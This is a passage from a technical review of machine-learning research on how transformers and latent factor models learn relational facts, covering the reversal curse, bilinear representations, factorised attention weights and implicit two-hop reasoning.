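To reduce the first problem, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict the answer's internal vector instead of its name. The model learned reversal with two-token names but did worse as more entities shared each token.

### A RESCAL-like structure in hidden states

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, ran a test much like the fifth-family test that all latent factor models had failed. They generated 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations and 36 facts per family. The training data included every fact about 500 families, but no father or mother facts about the other 500. The missing facts could be inferred from the rest. For example, if Emily's husband is Curtis and his son is Jacob, then Jacob's father is Curtis.

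Researchers trained 27 transformers from scratch, each with 206 million parameters, using nine strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All 27 fitted the training data perfectly, but those with weight decay below 1 had low accuracy on facts missing from that data. With stronger weight decay, some models were almost perfect on those facts and others still failed.

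Kim and his co-authors then looked inside two models, one that scored above 98% and one that scored below 40%. The lower score was probably close to chance, since each family has only three fathers and three mothers. For each relation, they fitted a matrix M so that sᵀMo was close to 1 for true facts and 0 for false ones, where s and o are the model's internal vectors for two people. This amounts to fitting RESCAL's relation matrices with the entity vectors fixed. They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others.

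In the successful model, the accuracy of these matrices peaked above 95% in the middle layers. Two alternatives, a fixed shift as in TransE and a linear map, scored about a third or less, no better than guessing. None of the three worked well in the failed model. The successful model's matrices also roughly satisfied RESCAL's conditions for inversion and composition. The transpose of the husband matrix predicted wives, and the product of the mother and husband matrices predicted fathers.

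These results are weaker evidence of kinship rules than they seem, because the families all appear to have the same structure. In each family, two couples each have a son and a daughter, and a child of one couple marries a child of the other and has a son and a daughter. A model could assign each person one of ten roles and learn which role is the father of which. With one dimension per role, each relation matrix would record which roles stand in that relation, and these matrices would pass both tests. One of the published tests also depends on this family structure. The transpose of the sister matrix predicts brothers only because nobody in these families has a sibling of the same sex.

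In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues changed a premise by adjusting the weights of a single layer until the model named a new husband for a woman. They then asked the model who the new husband's wife was and who the father of the woman's children was. Models with the RESCAL-like structure usually changed these answers to match, while the others almost never did. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices correlated closely with success on this test (R² = 0.939). The RESCAL-like models' answers therefore depended on the edited fact, although a model that used roles could produce the same result by giving the new husband the old one's role.

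Several differences could explain why these transformers succeeded where latent factor models had failed. The transformers had 500 complete families to learn from instead of four, and they used the same layers to compute the vectors for every person. The format of the data may also have helped. The researchers put each family's facts in one document and repeated it with the sentences in 1,000 random orders. In the complete families, the premises of a father fact often came before it in the same document, so training rewarded deducing the fact from text still in the model's context. Latent factor models, by contrast, learn from each fact separately.

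### Factorised and merged attention weights

A transformer's attention layers, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, also contain a factorisation. Each layer multiplies the vectors it reads by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. A single matrix could compute the same result, and theorists often merge the two to simplify their analysis. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that merging them can prevent a model from generalising.

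The synthetic data had 80 people in 20 groups of four. Each group was like the residents of one city, who all speak the same language. The training data gave everyone's city, but the language of only one resident per city. Both versions of a one-layer attention model fitted these facts perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices predicted the other residents' languages.

Because both versions can represent the same solutions, the difference must come from training. Huang and his co-authors prove that gradient descent favours different solutions in the two cases. Among the matrices that separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin, it favours the one with the smallest sum of squared entries when the model uses a merged matrix, and the one with the smallest trace norm (the sum of the singular values) when it uses two factors.

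A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose Ann and Ben both live in Paris, and the training data mention only Ann's language:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Ben's language. The trace norm is √5 (about 2.24) at x = 0, but only 2 at x = 1, where the two columns are equal. Minimising it therefore fills in the missing fact. In the full theorem, the correct language scores higher than every wrong one by at least √(m/n), capped at 1, where m and n are the numbers of residents per city whose language is known and unknown. With one known and three unknown, this minimum margin is about 0.58. The merged model gives all languages the same score.

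The factorised model thus completes a rectangle from three known corners, as low-rank models do when they fill in an ordering. It does this whether or not there is a good reason for the connection. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. Some tests paired cities with their real languages, while others used arbitrary links, such as one between countries and programming languages. The training data stated both facts for only 20% of the people.

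Huang and his co-authors measured the average rank of the correct answer among ten candidates, counting first place as 0. For real city-language pairs, the average was between 0.00 and 0.13. For arbitrary links, 17 of the 20 results were better than 2, the average for a model that could only identify the five candidates of the right type. They call the predictions based on arbitrary links hallucinations. But these links had no exceptions in the training data, so a model that learns rules from facts alone ought to learn them.

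Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same theory to reversal in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. In a one-layer model, "Alice's husband is Bob" trains the weights for Alice as an input and Bob as an output. Answering "Who is Bob's wife?" uses the weights for Bob as an input and Alice as an output, and they prove that training on forward facts alone gives all possible wives equal scores. They also prove that the model answers reversed questions correctly after training that includes sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which connect each person's roles as input and output.

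However, the proof sets the vector for "wife" to the negative of the vector for "husband". This is TransE's condition for inversion, so the theorem assumes the relation part of the rule and shows only that training can produce the rest.

In experiments with 100 couples, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters never learned reversal from plain identity sentences. Accuracy reached about 50% only when the training data included sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These sentences partly state the inversion rule, although the model still has to connect "Alice's husband" with Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names and 10% for three-token names, which fits Wang and Sun's explanation.

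Weight decay mattered here too. Accuracy was 12% at a strength of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Weight decay on two factors favours a small trace norm of their product, just as penalising the lengths of embeddings does in a latent factor model. This may also partly explain why Kim and colleagues' models needed weight decay.

### Two steps without written reasoning

A transformer can also compose facts in a way that latent factor models cannot. TransE scores grandmother(Alice, Bob) in a single calculation that doesn't involve Eve. A transformer could identify Eve in its lower layers, then use that result in its upper layers to look up Bob.

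Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested this with a random graph of 2,000 entities, each the subject of 20 facts. A query gives an entity and two relations, such as "Barack, wife, born in", and the model must answer without first writing "Michelle". Because the query names both relations, one general procedure, looking up two facts in turn, works for every pair of relations. An embedding model has to learn separately that a mother's mother is a grandmother.

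The training data contained every individual fact, along with two-step examples built from 95% of them. The researchers held out some two-step combinations of these facts for testing, and did not use the remaining 5% of facts in any two-step training example. An eight-layer transformer fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had answered at most 9.2% of the held-out combinations correctly. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. But its accuracy on combinations of the remaining 5% of facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

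Wang and colleagues explain this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, by how much the model has to store. The training data had 7.2 two-step examples for each single fact, so memorising everything would require storing 8.2 items per fact. A model that looks up one fact and then the next needs at most two copies of each. Weight decay and gradient descent gradually favour this more compact solution, much as a low rank favours shared patterns in an embedding model. With 18 two-step examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on held-out combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

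To find out how the model worked, the researchers replaced individual internal vectors and checked whether the answer changed. The lower layers found the middle entity, and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of that fact, but training favored storing it there only if it had appeared as the second step of an example.

Two later studies varied the two steps separately, again using all single facts in training. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern:

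| First fact used in two-step training examples | Second fact used in them | Result on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Learned |
| No | Yes | Learned later |
| Yes | No | Failed |
| No | No | Failed |

Ye and colleagues also removed certain facts from the second position only. The model then failed on exactly the queries that needed those facts as the second step, though it could use them as the first. It had learned to compose facts, but not as a rule that holds for all entities.

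Transformers differ most clearly from latent factor models in where they can use a fact. TransE has one vector for Eve and one for "mother", so it can use a fact that it fits exactly at any position in a chain. A transformer with different weights in each layer may store a fact in one layer but not in another.

If so, sharing weights between layers should help, and it does. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same four layers twice, the model learned all four cases in the table. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies repeated layers on longer chains as well as new combinations. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports that other work this year found that such models can follow longer chains than those in training if they repeat their layers more often.

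Venuto and Venuto show that an ordinary transformer can succeed too, if the data have the right form. They used a smaller graph, with 200 entities and 20 relations, and added a second copy of each fact with a meaningless placeholder token, which moved the relation to the position of the second relation in a two-step query. Although 5% of the facts never appeared in two-step training examples, the model learned to combine them and eventually reached perfect accuracy.

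The controls help to explain why. The model failed on combinations of the 5% when only those facts appeared in the new format. The other facts had to appear in it too, presumably because this connected the 5% to the procedure the model had learned from two-step examples. Without any two-step examples, the model failed on all combinations. The failure that Wang and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed limit of the architecture, but this remedy requires the experimenter to know in advance where the model will need each fact.

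Identity sentences are another possible remedy. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model trained only on single facts needs these sentences to answer two-step questions. They make the middle entity's vector as an answer resemble its vector as a subject. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) attributes the success of models trained with identity sentences to a stronger direct association between the first entity and the final answer. If that is right, the model can reach the correct conclusion without using the middle entity as a separate step. Venuto and Venuto trained a model on their own graph with identity sentences but no two-step examples, and it did not learn to compose.

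Results from large pretrained models are harder to interpret because ordinary text can state rules or their conclusions outright. A web page may explain that a mother's mother is a grandmother, or name Bob's grandmother. A correct answer is then poor evidence that the model learned the rule from separate facts, so most of these studies use invented facts.

Even so, language models trained on ordinary text do not readily learn to answer two-step questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models often fail to combine facts they learned separately unless they write out the middle step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained on general text with a very simple two-step question about birth years. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, and adding 500 tokens of background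 text removed most of the advantage over guessing. The leading commercial models are much larger, so these results do not show what they can do.
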